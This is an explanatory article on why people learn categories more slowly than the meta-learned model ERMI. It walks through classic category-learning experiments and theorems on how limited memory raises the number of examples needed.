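# Why People Learn More Slowly Than Optimal Models: Explanations from Limited Computation

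## What it means to learn more slowly than an optimal model

Category learning is learning to sort objects into groups from examples. Some psychologists compare people with neural networks built to learn about as well as the examples allow, and the networks learn faster. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) describe a network that, after two blocks of practice, sorted unfamiliar drawings of rockets much as people do after sixteen or more. Both practiced on the same nine rockets. The group suspects that limited computational resources, or other constraints in how a mind is built, explain at least part of the difference, but they did not test this.

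### The rocket experiment

The figure for human learners comes from Johansen and Palmeri (2002), *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* Their rockets varied in the shape of the wing, tail, nose and porthole. Each feature had two forms, so there were sixteen possible rockets. Participants practiced on nine of them, five in category A and four in category B.

On each practice trial, participants saw a rocket, chose A or B with no time limit, and were told whether they were correct. Each block showed the nine practice rockets once in random order, and practice lasted 32 blocks, or 288 trials. After blocks 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and 32, participants also did a transfer block, in which they sorted all sixteen rockets without feedback. Seven of the sixteen never appeared in practice. The way a learner sorts those seven is its generalisation pattern.

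Johansen and Palmeri measured generalisation only at those six points, so a pattern that first appears after block 16 could have formed at any time after block 8. Even so, two blocks contain 18 trials with feedback, while sixteen blocks contain 144.

The change over those trials is easiest to see if we write each rocket as four digits, one per feature. Category A holds 0001, 0101, 0100, 0010 and 1000, and category B holds 0011, 1001, 1110 and 1111. Zeros are more common in A and ones in B, but no single feature determines the category. Nobody saw 1010 during practice.

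A learner with a rule strategy looks at one feature. Using the rule "first digit 0 means A, first digit 1 means B", the learner classifies seven of the nine practice rockets correctly, gets 1000 and 0011 wrong, and puts 1010 in B.

A learner with a prototype strategy keeps an average of each category. The average A rocket is (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and the average B rocket is (0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75). If we add up the differences on each feature, 1010 is 2.4 away from the A average and 1.75 away from the B average, so the answer is again B.

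A learner with an exemplar strategy remembers each rocket and adds up the new rocket's similarity to the A rockets and to the B rockets. Suppose each mismatching feature cuts similarity to a fifth. The new rocket is one feature away from two A rockets (0010 and 1000) but only one B rocket (1110), and the totals are about 0.42 for A and 0.32 for B. Under the standard exemplar model, these totals give a 57 per cent chance of answering A. Because the margin is narrow, psychologists need many answers from many people to tell the strategies apart.

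The strategies also require people to remember very different amounts: one feature, two averages, or nine rockets with their labels. Johansen and Palmeri found that people generalised from single features early on, and later in a way that fits exemplar retrieval with attention to several features. They warned that a change in the information people use doesn't prove a switch between separate mental systems. The sixteen-block figure refers to the later pattern of generalisation.

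### Bayes-optimal learning

Calling people slow learners requires a standard to compare them with. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning algorithm beats any other. *Meta-learned models of cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) explains that "optimal" therefore has a meaning only once someone has specified which problems the learner will face. A Bayes-optimal learner starts with the correct prior, meaning the true probabilities of the different problems it might meet, and uses all the information in its examples.

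In their example, a biologist has measured three specimens of a new insect, at 16, 12 and 15 cm, and wants to predict the length of the next. Suppose average lengths vary across species around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The three specimens average 14.3 cm. Combining this with the prior expectation of 10 cm using Bayes' rule gives an estimated species average of about 13.8 cm. With a hundred specimens, the prior would hardly affect the estimate.

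The posterior predictive distribution is the full forecast for the next specimen, taking into account every average the species might have, weighted by how probable each now is. Aitchison proved in 1975 that no other forecast has a higher expected log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what then happened. Any other forecast falls short by its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior predictive distribution, and this divergence is never negative.

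Even an optimal learner may need time, depending on how reliable it expects the labels to be. A learner with perfect memory, certain that a rocket's label never changes, would sort the nine practice rockets without error from the second block on. A learner whose earlier problems included unreliable labels should be a little more cautious and wait for repetition.

### Meta-learning

Exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible for most realistic priors, and nobody can write down the prior for the categories people meet in daily life. Meta-learning avoids both difficulties by training a network on many problems until it learns new problems of that kind well.

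Jagadish and colleagues had the language model Claude 2 write the collection. One task was to sort foods into healthy and unhealthy by their sodium, fat and protein. The group produced about 9,000 tasks that, like the rockets, had four features, and checked that the tasks' statistics resembled those of 28 real-world classification problems. They call the resulting model ecologically rational meta-learned inference, or ERMI.

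Training has two loops. In the inner loop the network goes through one task trial by trial and predicts each label from the item in front of it and all the earlier items and labels. In the outer loop an optimiser adjusts the network's weights, θ, so that those predictions improve across the whole collection. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\theta}(y_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\; y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right]$$

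where x_t is the item on trial t, y_t is its correct label, and the expectation runs over the tasks in the collection. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11 on that trial, and one that gives it 0.5 scores −0.69. The sum covers every trial, including the first few, so training directly favours networks that need few examples. That is worth keeping in mind when the finished network turns out to be quick.

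The group also assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random each time a task came up, so the weights could not store a fact such as "salty foods carry label 1". The network could score well only by working out the labels from the examples given so far. After 500,000 rounds of this, the researchers froze the weights. From then on, the only thing that changes between trials is the record of earlier items and labels that the network takes as input. Its predictions still improve as the record grows, so the frozen network is itself a learning algorithm.

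This algorithm should come close to the Bayes-optimal one because the outer loop maximises the quantity on which Aitchison showed that no method can beat Bayesian prediction. A network with the best possible score would therefore give the Bayes-optimal predictions. For this to happen, Binz and colleagues note, the network must be flexible enough to represent those predictions, and training must find them. They know of no theorem that guarantees that training will find them. In practice, networks trained this way have often come very close, and the predictions of their own insect network closely resemble the exact answer.

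This weak guarantee covers only the kind of task in the collection. Jagadish and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on artificial tasks in which a straight boundary divides the categories. By the same reasoning, that network is near-optimal for its own tasks, but it put all but one of the new rockets mostly in category B, quite unlike people. So what "slower than optimal" means always depends on which tasks the optimum is for.

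### Limited computation

On trial 140, ERMI still has trial 3 available as input, exactly as it happened. A person almost certainly doesn't.

The idea that a theory of rational behaviour should account for such limits goes back to Simon (1953), whose *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed a model of choice for organisms of limited computational ability. In the later, published version, Simon described the task as replacing the all-round rationality of "economic man" with a kind that suits the information and computing power organisms actually have.

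*Computational rationality* (Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum, 2015) defines the best decision as the one with the highest expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of computation. In its example, a driver sees a traffic jam ahead and has a few seconds to decide whether to take the exit. More thought improves the decision by less and less, while the harm from delay keeps growing, so at some point it's better to stop thinking and act. The same reasoning can make apparent errors look sensible. A mind that samples only a few hypotheses, because weighing all of them would take too much computation, tends to stick with the ones it favoured early, even after the evidence has turned against them. Readers do this when a sentence misleads them halfway through.

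Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, put the trade-off into a formula. Among the mental procedures h that a brain can carry out, the resource-rational one is

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{utility of the result}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of running } h]$$

where the cost is the time and mental capacity that the procedure uses up, valued at what they could have earned elsewhere. People needn't solve this equation in their heads. In Lieder and Griffiths's view evolution, childhood development and experience have mostly solved it for them. To build a model, a researcher states the problem, proposes a class of procedures and their costs, finds the procedure with the best trade-off, compares it with behaviour, and revises the assumptions if the match is poor.

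That last step is weak. If researchers can adjust the assumed limits until the model behaves like people, a good match is not much evidence that people have those limits, so independent evidence is needed. Lieder and Griffiths present the approach as a method, not a finished theory of the mind, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. People could also have tight limits and make poor use of what they have. Limited computation could then explain slow learning even if people were not resource-rational.

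"Limited computation" can refer to two different limits, a distinction Binz and colleagues borrow from the information theorist Thomas Cover. One is on the number of bits needed to store an algorithm (its description length), and the other is on the space, time or effort needed to run it. The Rubik's cube, which Griffiths (2020) discusses in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, illustrates the difference. A computer can unscramble any cube in at most 20 moves by consulting a huge table of shortest paths. The fastest human solvers use methods that fit in a short booklet but take around 50 moves, so they need far less storage but take longer to carry out.

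A neural network's storage demands come from its weights, and its running demands come from its activations, the temporary values it computes as it works, as Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues noted in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023 preprint). Researchers can restrict either. A storage limit would restrict which learning procedures the rocket learner can have, while a running limit would restrict how much of the last hundred trials the procedure can use. A running limit ought to impair learning more when the person is distracted, but a storage limit needn't.

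### The explanation in five steps

Limits don't automatically make a learner slow. Griffiths argues that because human lives are short and data are scarce, people have to bring strong expectations to a new problem to learn it from little data. On that account, people should learn quickly. Using people's limits to explain why they take sixteen blocks requires a chain of claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

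1. People are slower than the model. The comparison has to use the same items, the same feedback and the same measure, and it has to separate the learning rate (how fast performance improves) from the ceiling (the level at which it stops improving).
2. The model is a fair standard. Its training tasks have to resemble the problems that human minds are adapted to, and it must not have information that people lack. ERMI gets each rocket as four clean numbers. A person first has to notice that the porthole matters.
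3. People have a limit that the model lacks, and there is evidence for that limit apart from the slow learning it is supposed to explain.
4. Adding that limit slows the model in the way people are slow. Making the model worse is easy. A good account would have it lean on single features early, as people do, and arrive at the human generalisation pattern only after many more blocks.
5. No rival explains the gap as well. Participants may be bored. They may have learned the categories perfectly well and still answer somewhat at random, or they may come to the laboratory expecting a different sort of problem from the one the experimenter has set.

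Step 2 matters because ERMI might learn quickly only because its training tasks happen to suit the rockets, or because it is given their features and doesn't have to pick them out by looking. In either case, a limit on its computation that closed the gap with people would be correcting for the wrong thing, even if the learning curves then matched closely.

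## How far apart the learning curves are

Jagadish and colleagues ran ERMI through three well-known category-learning experiments, and it learned faster than people in all three. It is harder to say how much faster, because a block of practice is 16 trials in one experiment, 56 in another and 9 in the rocket study, and each comparison uses a different measure of learning.

### ERMI's training

Claude 2 wrote the training tasks from two prompts. The first asked for the names of the features and the two categories, for 250 experiments at a time. The second supplied one set of names and asked for a long list of items, each with its numbers and label. The items in the three human experiments have three, four and six features, so the researchers made separate collections of 11,518, 8,950 and 12,911 tasks, respectively. Many of the tasks concern food, music or vehicles. The researchers also tried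 GPT-4, but it mostly wrote code that drew the numbers at random and labelled the items by a simple formula, such as whether two features add up to more than a third.

Claude 2's tasks resemble real ones more than artificial linear tasks do, though on some measures they get only about halfway. The average correlation between two features is 0.21 in the 28 real-world problems, 0.11 in Claude 2's tasks and zero in the artificial ones. On an index of how much prediction depends on just a few features, the scores are 0.45, 0.38 and 0.32 respectively. Claude 2's tasks are closer to the real ones in how predictable their labels are. Logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features, levels off at about 75 per cent correct on both, and at nearly 100 per cent on the artificial tasks. ERMI's training therefore included many tasks whose labels no simple formula could fully predict.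 This should slow its learning a little in a laboratory task, where the labels are always right, but it still learns faster than people there.

The network is a tiny transformer, the design behind modern language models, with six layers and 64 numbers representing each trial. In each layer, eight "attention heads" score every earlier trial for relevance to the current one, then blend the contents of those trials in proportion to the scores. If the current figure matches one from the first block, the network can give that early trial nearly all the weight and reuse its label. It can use any number of earlier trials at once.

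ERMI also does well outside psychology. It was tested on 23 real data sets, each cut down to four features. After seeing 30 labelled examples, it classified 70.95 per cent of the remaining cases correctly, compared with 70.51 per cent for TabPFN, a network for tables of data with 64 times as many parameters, and 70.17 per cent for XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. Those margins are about the size of the statistical uncertainty, so ERMI is roughly level with good general-purpose methods and is a strong model to compare people with.

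### Shepard's six problems

In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a study in which people sorted eight figures that varied in shape, size and colour. The researchers divided the figures into two categories in six different ways. In a Type 1 problem, one feature determines the category, so all the black figures might go together. In Type 2, the category depends on two features together. Black triangles and white squares might belong to one category, for example, so neither colour nor shape helps on its own. Types 3, 4 and 5 have a one-feature rule with exceptions. In Type 6 all three features matter, and people in effect have to memorise every figure.

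The human curves come from a 1994 replication by Robert Nosofsky and colleagues. Each of the 120 participants did two of the problems, which gives 40 people per type. They practised in blocks of 16 trials until they completed four runs of eight trials without an error or reached 400 trials.

People stopped making errors on Type 1 after four blocks, or 64 trials. On Type 6 they were still wrong about 10.6 per cent of the time after fifteen blocks, or 240 trials. ERMI's error levelled off after four blocks, while people kept improving to the end on most types.

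To put a number on this, the group fitted a curve to the error rate in block t:

$$\text{error}(t) = a\,e^{-bt} + c$$

Here c is the level at which the error settles, a is how far above that level it starts, and b is how quickly it falls. The fitted b was 1.24 for ERMI and 0.44 for people, so ERMI approaches its final level nearly three times as fast. ERMI halves its remaining distance from that level about every 9 trials, and people do so about every 25.

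The fitted rate of 0.44 describes the group's average and may not describe any single member. If each person discovered the Type 1 rule in a single moment, one on trial 10, another on trial 30 and another on trial 60, the average error would still fall smoothly.

The table gives the average error rates in per cent, first over all fifteen blocks and then over a shorter comparison of six blocks that also includes Claude 2.

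| Problem | People, 15 blocks | ERMI, 15 blocks | People, 6 blocks | ERMI, 6 blocks | Claude 2, 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| Type 2 | 5.7 | 8.9 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 5.2 |
| Type 3 | 10.2 | 8.6 | 21.6 | 13.2 | 4.0 |
| Type 4 | 11.2 | 8.3 | 23.1 | 12.5 | 3.7 |
| Type 5 | 12.1 | 8.9 | 23.0 | 13.6 | 4.8 |
| Type 6 | 20.5 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 18.0 | 7.5 |

On Types 1 and 2, ERMI makes more errors than people. Its error rate levels off sooner than theirs, but at a higher level, partly because the group set its decision noise to best match the human curves. On Types 3 to 6, people make more errors than ERMI, and well over one and a half times as many in the first six blocks.

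People do comparatively well when a short rule covers every figure and badly when they have to remember particular figures, so they don't look like a uniformly slowed-down ERMI. A limit on memory for individual items would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of looking for neat rules and giving them up reluctantly. The table is consistent with both explanations.

ERMI's error rate on Type 2 is fairly close to the human rate, but the problem's rank in the order of difficulty is wrong. People make about half as many errors on Type 2 as on Types 3, 4 and 5, whereas ERMI makes slightly more errors on it than on those three. Jagadish and colleagues count this order against Claude 2 as a model of people, but over six blocks ERMI and Claude 2 rank the six problems identically. The differences between ERMI's error rates on Types 2 to 5 are small enough to be chance, but ERMI still lacks the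 advantage that people have on Type 2.

Claude 2 learned faster than ERMI, and its error on most types was near zero after three blocks, or 48 trials. The group described the figures to it in words and listed all the earlier trials and correct answers in the prompt. People in the laboratory have no such list to look back on, and a fairer comparison would give them one. Claude 2's training text may also have included accounts of Shepard's experiment, which is among the most famous in the field. The model dates from 2023, and today's models are far more capable.

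ERMI nevertheless predicts individual answers well. In 2017 Simon Badham and colleagues had 96 adults aged 18 to 87 work through the first four problem types, for up to 96 trials each. Jagadish and colleagues compared eight models on those answers and estimated that ERMI best described 43 per cent of the people. An older Bayesian model, which groups similar items into clusters, came second with 41 per cent. The standard exemplar model fitted the answers more closely than ERMI, but the scoring penalises each adjustable parameter, and ERMI has only one, the decision noise. ERMI can score well and still learn too quickly because the scoring doesn't test learning speed separately.

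### Made-up words with exceptions

The second comparison comes from *Prototypes in the Mist*, in which Smith and Minda (1998) asked whether people sort new things with a prototype or an exemplar strategy, and whether their strategy changes with practice. Their participants learned to sort fourteen six-letter nonsense words.

The prototypes of the two categories, for instance *gafuzi* and *wysero*, had different letters in every position. If we write *gafuzi* as 000000 and *wysero* as 111111, the first category contained 000000, five words that differed from it in one letter, and one exception, 111101, which differed from *wysero* in only one letter. The second category had the same structure, with 000100 as its exception. Sixteen students learned these categories over 560 trials, in ten blocks of 56, and saw every word four times per block. They heard a whoop after a correct answer and a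 buzz after a wrong one.

Smith and Minda fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to each student's answers in each block and measured the squared error of each model. Over the first three blocks, the prototype model had the lower error, 0.47 against 0.56. Over the last three, the exemplar model's error was much lower, 0.30 against 0.65.

For more than 200 trials, students put the exceptions in the wrong category about as reliably as they put the ordinary words in the right one. By then the buzzer had corrected them on sixteen presentations of each exception, whereas a learner who had perfect memory and trusted the labels would need only one correction.

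ERMI switched from prototype-like to exemplar-like behavior much sooner than people did. According to Jagadish and colleagues, the prototype model describes people better for the first five blocks, or 280 trials, while the exemplar model describes ERMI better from the second block, which starts on trial 57. A prototype model can never sort the exceptions correctly, because they resemble the average of the wrong category. So the switch mostly marks when a learner starts getting the two exception words right.

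Researchers dispute whether people begin with prototypes. In 2002 Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki objected that Smith and Minda had confused what people remember with how they turn it into an answer. In the basic exemplar model, if a word is three times as similar to category A as to category B, a person answers A 75 per cent of the time. A more decisive person with the same memories might answer A 90 per cent of the time. The exemplar model can allow for this by raising both similarity totals to a power before comparing them. Squaring them, for example, turns a ratio of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1. Nosofsky and Zaki argued that, with this addition, the exemplar model accounts for all of Smith and Minda's results, including the early blocks.

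Vanpaemel and Navarro (2007), in *Representational Shifts During Category Learning*, fitted 49 models to the same data. The models ranged from the pure prototype model, which stores one average per category (2 items in total), to one that stores every word separately (14 items). The intermediate models assume that a person averages some words and remembers others individually. The pure prototype model was best in the first two blocks, and a model with 12 stored items was best in the last. Over the blocks in between, the number of stored items in the best model rose almost linearly.

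When they compared only the two extremes, the exemplar model overtook the prototype model between the fourth and fifth blocks, about 224 trials in, slightly earlier than Jagadish and colleagues reported. The reanalysis supports the shift, but it doesn't answer the objection because its models turn similarity into answers by the standard rule, without Nosofsky and Zaki's extra exponent.

The dispute over what people were storing matters less for the question of speed than it might seem, because either way they kept getting the exceptions wrong for 200 trials. The reanalysis does call into question whether people switched suddenly after five blocks. If they changed steadily from the start, the point at which one model begins to fit better than another depends on which models are compared.

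The delay also depends on the categories. In another experiment, Smith and Minda used four four-letter words per category, and the words within a category resembled each other much less. The prototype model had no advantage at any stage. Vanpaemel and Navarro found it ahead only in the first block. People seem to start memorising at once when there is little to memorise and the category averages are of little use, so the long delay with words like *gafuzi* is partly due to the materials.

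### The rockets again

The third comparison is the rocket experiment in *Are there representational shifts during category learning?*, the source of the contrast between two blocks and sixteen. Johansen and Palmeri recruited 198 people and analysed data from 130. If they excluded the other 68 for never learning the categories, a common reason for exclusion, the reported results overstate how quickly people learn.

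At the end of the experiment, people put four of the seven new rockets mostly in category B and three mostly in category A. ERMI favoured the same category as people for six of the seven. The distance between people's seven probabilities and ERMI's was 0.29, which works out at a typical difference of 11 percentage points per rocket. For the network trained only on linear tasks, the distance was 0.67, or about 25 points per rocket.

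The exception is T2 (1010), the rocket used above to tell the strategies apart. People mostly called it B, while ERMI was split evenly between the two categories. ERMI's split is close to the exemplar strategy's answer, whereas a rule based on the first or third digit puts the rocket in B.

People who generalised from single features early on may have kept some of that emphasis after 32 blocks, while ERMI may never have had it, but this is only a guess. Jagadish and colleagues suggest a different possible explanation, that T2 has only two features with the value 1 while the other rockets people put in B have three, and leave the question to future work.

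The widest gap, two blocks against sixteen or more, makes people look at least eight times slower, but it has the weakest support and is the hardest for a reader to check. The group plotted ERMI's predictions after 32 blocks of practice and compared them with people's results after the same amount. The claim that ERMI already showed the pattern after two blocks appears only in one sentence about the model's limitations, with no figures and no criterion for a match. The claim is believable, given how the network uses its record of earlier trials.

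### Trials instead of blocks

Converting the blocks to trials puts the three gaps side by side.

| Experiment | Trials per block | Sign of learning | People | ERMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shepard's problems | 16 | Halving the error that is still to go | 25 trials | 9 trials |
| Smith and Minda's words | 56 | Exemplar model fits better than prototype model | after 224 to 280 trials | after about 56 trials |
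| Rockets | 9 | Human pattern of sorting new items | between trials 73 and 144, or later | by trial 18 |

ERMI learns roughly three times as fast as people in the first row, four or five times as fast in the second and at least four times as fast in the third. These ratios are imprecise because a block of 56 trials is too long to show a change that takes ten, and because Johansen and Palmeri did not test people between blocks 8 and 16. The ratios also measure different things, so the larger one in the second row doesn't show that strategy lags further behind than accuracy. In all three rows, people need several times as many trials as ERMI, though their average error is lower than ERMI's on Shepard's two easiest problems.

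### An older gap: revising beliefs

Psychologists found that people learn more slowly than an optimal standard long before anyone trained a network to serve as that standard. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards and others studied how people revise their beliefs when they see evidence, and Edwards reviewed the results in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968). His best-known example uses two bags of poker chips, one with 700 red and 300 blue chips and the other with 300 red and 700 blue. A coin toss picks a bag, and someone draws twelve chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The task is to estimate the probability that this is the mostly red bag.

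The right answer is 97 per cent, but most people answer between 70 and 80 per cent. By Bayes' rule, each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. With four more reds than blues, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1.

Edwards concluded that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but by too little, and that it takes two to five observations to change their beliefs as much as one should. The chip example falls within that range. An answer of 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1, which a surplus of only 1.3 red chips would justify. The actual surplus was four, so the person treated about three observations as one.

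That range covers the first two ratios in the table above, but the tasks have little in common, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence. Edwards's task is useful because Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, so the comparison doesn't rely on a network whose training tasks may not resemble human experience. His participants knew what the bags contained and how the experimenter had picked one, and they didn't have to work out which features mattered. They still responded as though they had seen much less evidence than they had. A limit on computation could explain this, but so could a suspicion that the chips were not drawn quite as randomly as the experimenter said.

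### The authors' explanation

ERMI outperforms people, but Jagadish and colleagues wrote that "this gap can (at least partially) be closed by incorporating limited computational resources" or other constraints on the network's architecture. They cited earlier work on meta-learned models with resource limits and on networks with brain-like designs, but they tested neither idea.

Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, extended the approach to fifteen experiments on category learning, function learning (predicting one number from another, such as weight from calories) and decisions between two options. The category results are the ones from 2024, and Claude 2 is again the only language model the group tested directly. The paper mistakenly states that Shepard's problems have the same order of difficulty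 for ERMI as for people, but the error rates for Type 2 contradict this. In one place it also describes people as moving from exemplars to prototypes, the reverse of what Smith and Minda found.

The new experiments mostly measure how closely ERMI's answers resemble people's and provide little evidence about learning speed, though one is suggestive. In a 2024 study by Daniel Little and colleagues, 177 people looked at scatter plots on paper and drew the curve they thought lay behind the points. Given the same points, ERMI came closer to the drawn curves than a network trained on a hand-written set of likely functions. ERMI's average squared error was 0.017, against 0.026 for the other network, where the points filled the plot, and 0.022 against 0.042 where people had to extend the curve beyond the points.

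All the points stayed in view, so people did not have to remember them. If memory is what slows people down, they should come closest to an unlimited learner in this kind of task. Testing this would require running the same learning problem with and without the earlier examples on display, then comparing both groups with ERMI.

Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that their models "largely ignore the role of cognitive constraints", and they name attention, working memory and the capacity to represent things as limits worth adding. They also suggest that the training tasks may already reflect such limits. Claude 2, which wrote the tasks, learned from text by people, so the tasks may reflect what limited human minds notice and find worth recording. Because the labels in those tasks are meant to be correct values rather than human guesses, any such influence would have to come through which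 features the tasks use and how simply those features are related.

Limits built into the training tasks can't account for the gap in speed, because ERMI trained on these tasks and still learned several times faster than people. If anything, training on simple tasks should make a learner faster on simple laboratory problems. The limits matter more when researchers try to close the gap by restricting the network, as they have since done with BERMI, a version of ERMI with limited capacity. If the tasks already favour what a limited mind can handle, an added restriction may count part of the same limit twice. The size of the restriction that best matches people would then be a poor estimate of how limited people are.

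## What mathematics says about memory limits and the number of examples needed

Restricting ERMI to make it more like people makes sense only if the restriction slows learning, and some restrictions don't. Whether a restriction slows learning depends on the problem and on how well the learner uses its memory. A puzzle small enough to work out by hand shows how much both can matter.

### One rule at a time

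Suppose items have D yes/no features, each independently yes or no with equal probability. One feature decides the label, but the learner doesn't know which one or which of its values goes with category A, so there are 2D possible rules, or six with three features.

An ideal learner keeps a list of the rules and strikes out every one that an example refutes. The first example removes exactly half the list, because for each feature one direction fits the item and the other doesn't. After that, each new example refutes any given wrong rule half the time. A wrong rule survives k further examples with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so all D−1 wrong rules are gone with probability (1−2⁻ᵏ)ᴰ⁻¹. Adding up the chances that at least one is still standing gives the mean number of examples:

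$$1+\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left[1-\left(1-2^{-k}\right)^{D-1}\right]\;\approx\;\log_2 D+2.3$$

The exact sum is 3.7 examples for three features and 6.3 for sixteen.

Now take a learner that remembers a single rule. It adopts a rule that fits the first example and keeps it until it fails. Then it picks at random among the rules that fit the item in front of it. Exactly D rules fit any item, one per feature, and one of those is right, so each pick succeeds with probability 1/D. A wrong pick survives for two more examples on average. After a wrong first pick, the learner therefore has a chance of 1/(2D) of reaching the right rule on each later example, which takes 2D examples on average:

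$$1+\left(1-\frac{1}{D}\right)\cdot 2D \;=\; 2D-1$$

That is 5 examples for three features and 31 for sixteen.

The comparison is a little unfair to the ideal learner, which has to rule out every alternative, while the one-rule learner only has to reach the right rule and can't confirm that it has. So the table also includes a learner that keeps a perfect list of the surviving rules and answers by one chosen at random until an example refutes it. The remaining row shows a one-rule learner that searches more systematically. When its rule fails, it moves to the next feature on a fixed list and takes whichever direction fits the current item.

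| Learner | Has to remember | Examples, D = 3 | Examples, D = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, random replacement | 1 rule | 5 | 31 |
| One rule, fixed order | 1 rule | 3 | 16 |
| Full list, until it answers by the right rule | a mark for each of 2D rules | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Full list, until one rule is left | a mark for each of 2D rules | 3.7 | 6.3 |

With sixteen features, one rule takes 5 bits to store and the full list takes 32, but a learner that stores only one rule needs several times as many examples. With three features, it needs almost no extra examples if it works in a fixed order, and the random learner needs two extra because it uses its memory poorly. Slow learning on a small problem is therefore weak evidence of a small memory. A learner that stores only one rule should fall further behind as the number of features grows, and experimenters can test whether people do.

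Psychologists in the 1960s used the random one-rule learner as a model of people. In *Presolution Dimensional Shifts*, Trabasso and Bower (1966) gave each feature a weight for how noticeable it is, and set the chance of picking it after an error to its share of the total weight. If the deciding feature's share is c, the mean number of examples needed becomes 2/c − 1. With three features, the mean is 3 if the deciding feature is twice as noticeable as each of the others and 9 if it is half as noticeable, although the learner's memory is the same in both cases. Trabasso and Bower also pointed out that the model would need changing if people remember anything about the rules they have already tried. People do seem to remember something. According to Kenoyer (1970), in *Some Hypothesis Theory Models for Performance in Concept Learning Tasks*, Levine's 1966 research led psychologists to reject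 the assumption that people put a failed rule back in the pool.

So people should do better than this forgetful learner, but on Shepard's easiest problem they do worse. Each wrong pick leads to exactly one error, and with three features the learner makes two wrong picks on average. A blind guess on the first trial adds half an error, for a total of 2.5. People's error rate on Type 1 was 2.0 per cent over 240 trials, or 4.8 errors. Remembering only one rule is about as tight a memory limit as anyone could propose, yet it still doesn't make learning as slow as people's. The most likely reason is that the learner in the puzzle knows that a single feature decides the answer, while participants have to consider other kinds of rule as well.

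### Learning parity

In the puzzle, a small memory costs at most a factor of about six. For other problems the factor can be astronomical.

In parity learning, each example is a random setting of n switches, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the switches in a secret subset are on. Each example gives one equation about the subset, so a learner that stores the equations can solve for the subset after slightly more than n examples. Storing them takes about n² bits of memory, because each equation takes about n bits. A learner that tests the possible subsets one by one needs only a little over n bits, but there are 2ⁿ subsets to test.

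Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples, whatever computation it does between them. His proof treats each memory state as a set of equations that the learner knows to be true. To succeed, the learner has to reach a state whose equations determine a good part of the secret. On the way to any particular state of that kind, a random example helps only if it falls in a small special set. This is exponentially unlikely, and it has to happen a number of times proportional to n. The chance of reaching that state is therefore around 2 to the power of minus a constant times n². A learner with too little memory has too few states for its total chance of reaching any successful one to be large.

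Shepard's Type 6 is a parity problem, since its label depends on whether an odd number of the three features have a given value. Raz's theorem doesn't explain why people find it hard, because the theorem describes what happens as the number of features, n, grows. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) gives the theorem with definite constants. A learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs at least 2 to the power n/25 examples. With a thousand features, a learner with less than 40,000 bits needs over a trillion examples. With three, a learner with less than 0.36 of a bit needs at least 1.09 examples. Until n is around 190, the bound is below the roughly n examples that even a learner with unlimited memory needs.

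Three features have eight subsets, and odd can mean A or B, so there are sixteen possible rules. A learner could remember one rule at a time and, whenever it fails, pick another at random from all sixteen. This learner would need four bits of memory and would find the right rule after 29 examples on average. People were still making errors on Type 6 after 240 trials. A shortage of memory in Raz's sense can't explain this. More likely, they never think in terms of odd and even.

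The rules people learn in laboratories also tend to involve few features. Berg and colleagues review an extension of Raz's result to secret subsets of a fixed size, but it covers only subsets whose size grows fast enough with n, so it does not apply to a rule on two or three features out of many.

### Repeated items and smaller prices

Raz assumed a stream of fresh random examples, but participants see the same eight or nine items in every block. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) shows that the trade-off for parity still holds for learners that go through the same examples any fixed number of times.

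For more ordinary problems the price is gentler. Brown, Bun and Smith (2022), in *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models*, studied learners that see each example once, and Li, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Multi-Pass Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Problems*, extended their result to repeated passes. If an example has d bits, the best rule takes κ bits to write down, and the learner goes L times through N examples, then, up to constants and logarithms,

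$$\text{memory in bits}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{d\,\kappa^{2}}{N L}$$

A learner that exactly meets this bound needs twice as many presentations if its memory is halved. Li and colleagues interpret their bound as showing that new examples are at least as useful as the same number of repeated ones. The formula leaves out constants, so we can't use it to calculate a figure for nine rockets, but it suggests that the number of presentations needed rises gradually as memory shrinks, without the sharp jump in Raz's result.

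Extra memory does not always reduce the number of examples needed. *XOR-Functions and Beyond in the Random Query Model* (Garg, Sundaresan and Velusamy, 2026) studies a learner that sees one randomly chosen position of a fixed list at a time, with repeats, and has to answer a question about the whole list. If the list shows which of sixteen lamps are on, and the question is whether all of them are, the learner needs only one bit to record whether it has seen a lamp that is off. That bit holds the answer once every lamp has come up, which takes 54 looks on average, and more memory would not reduce that number.

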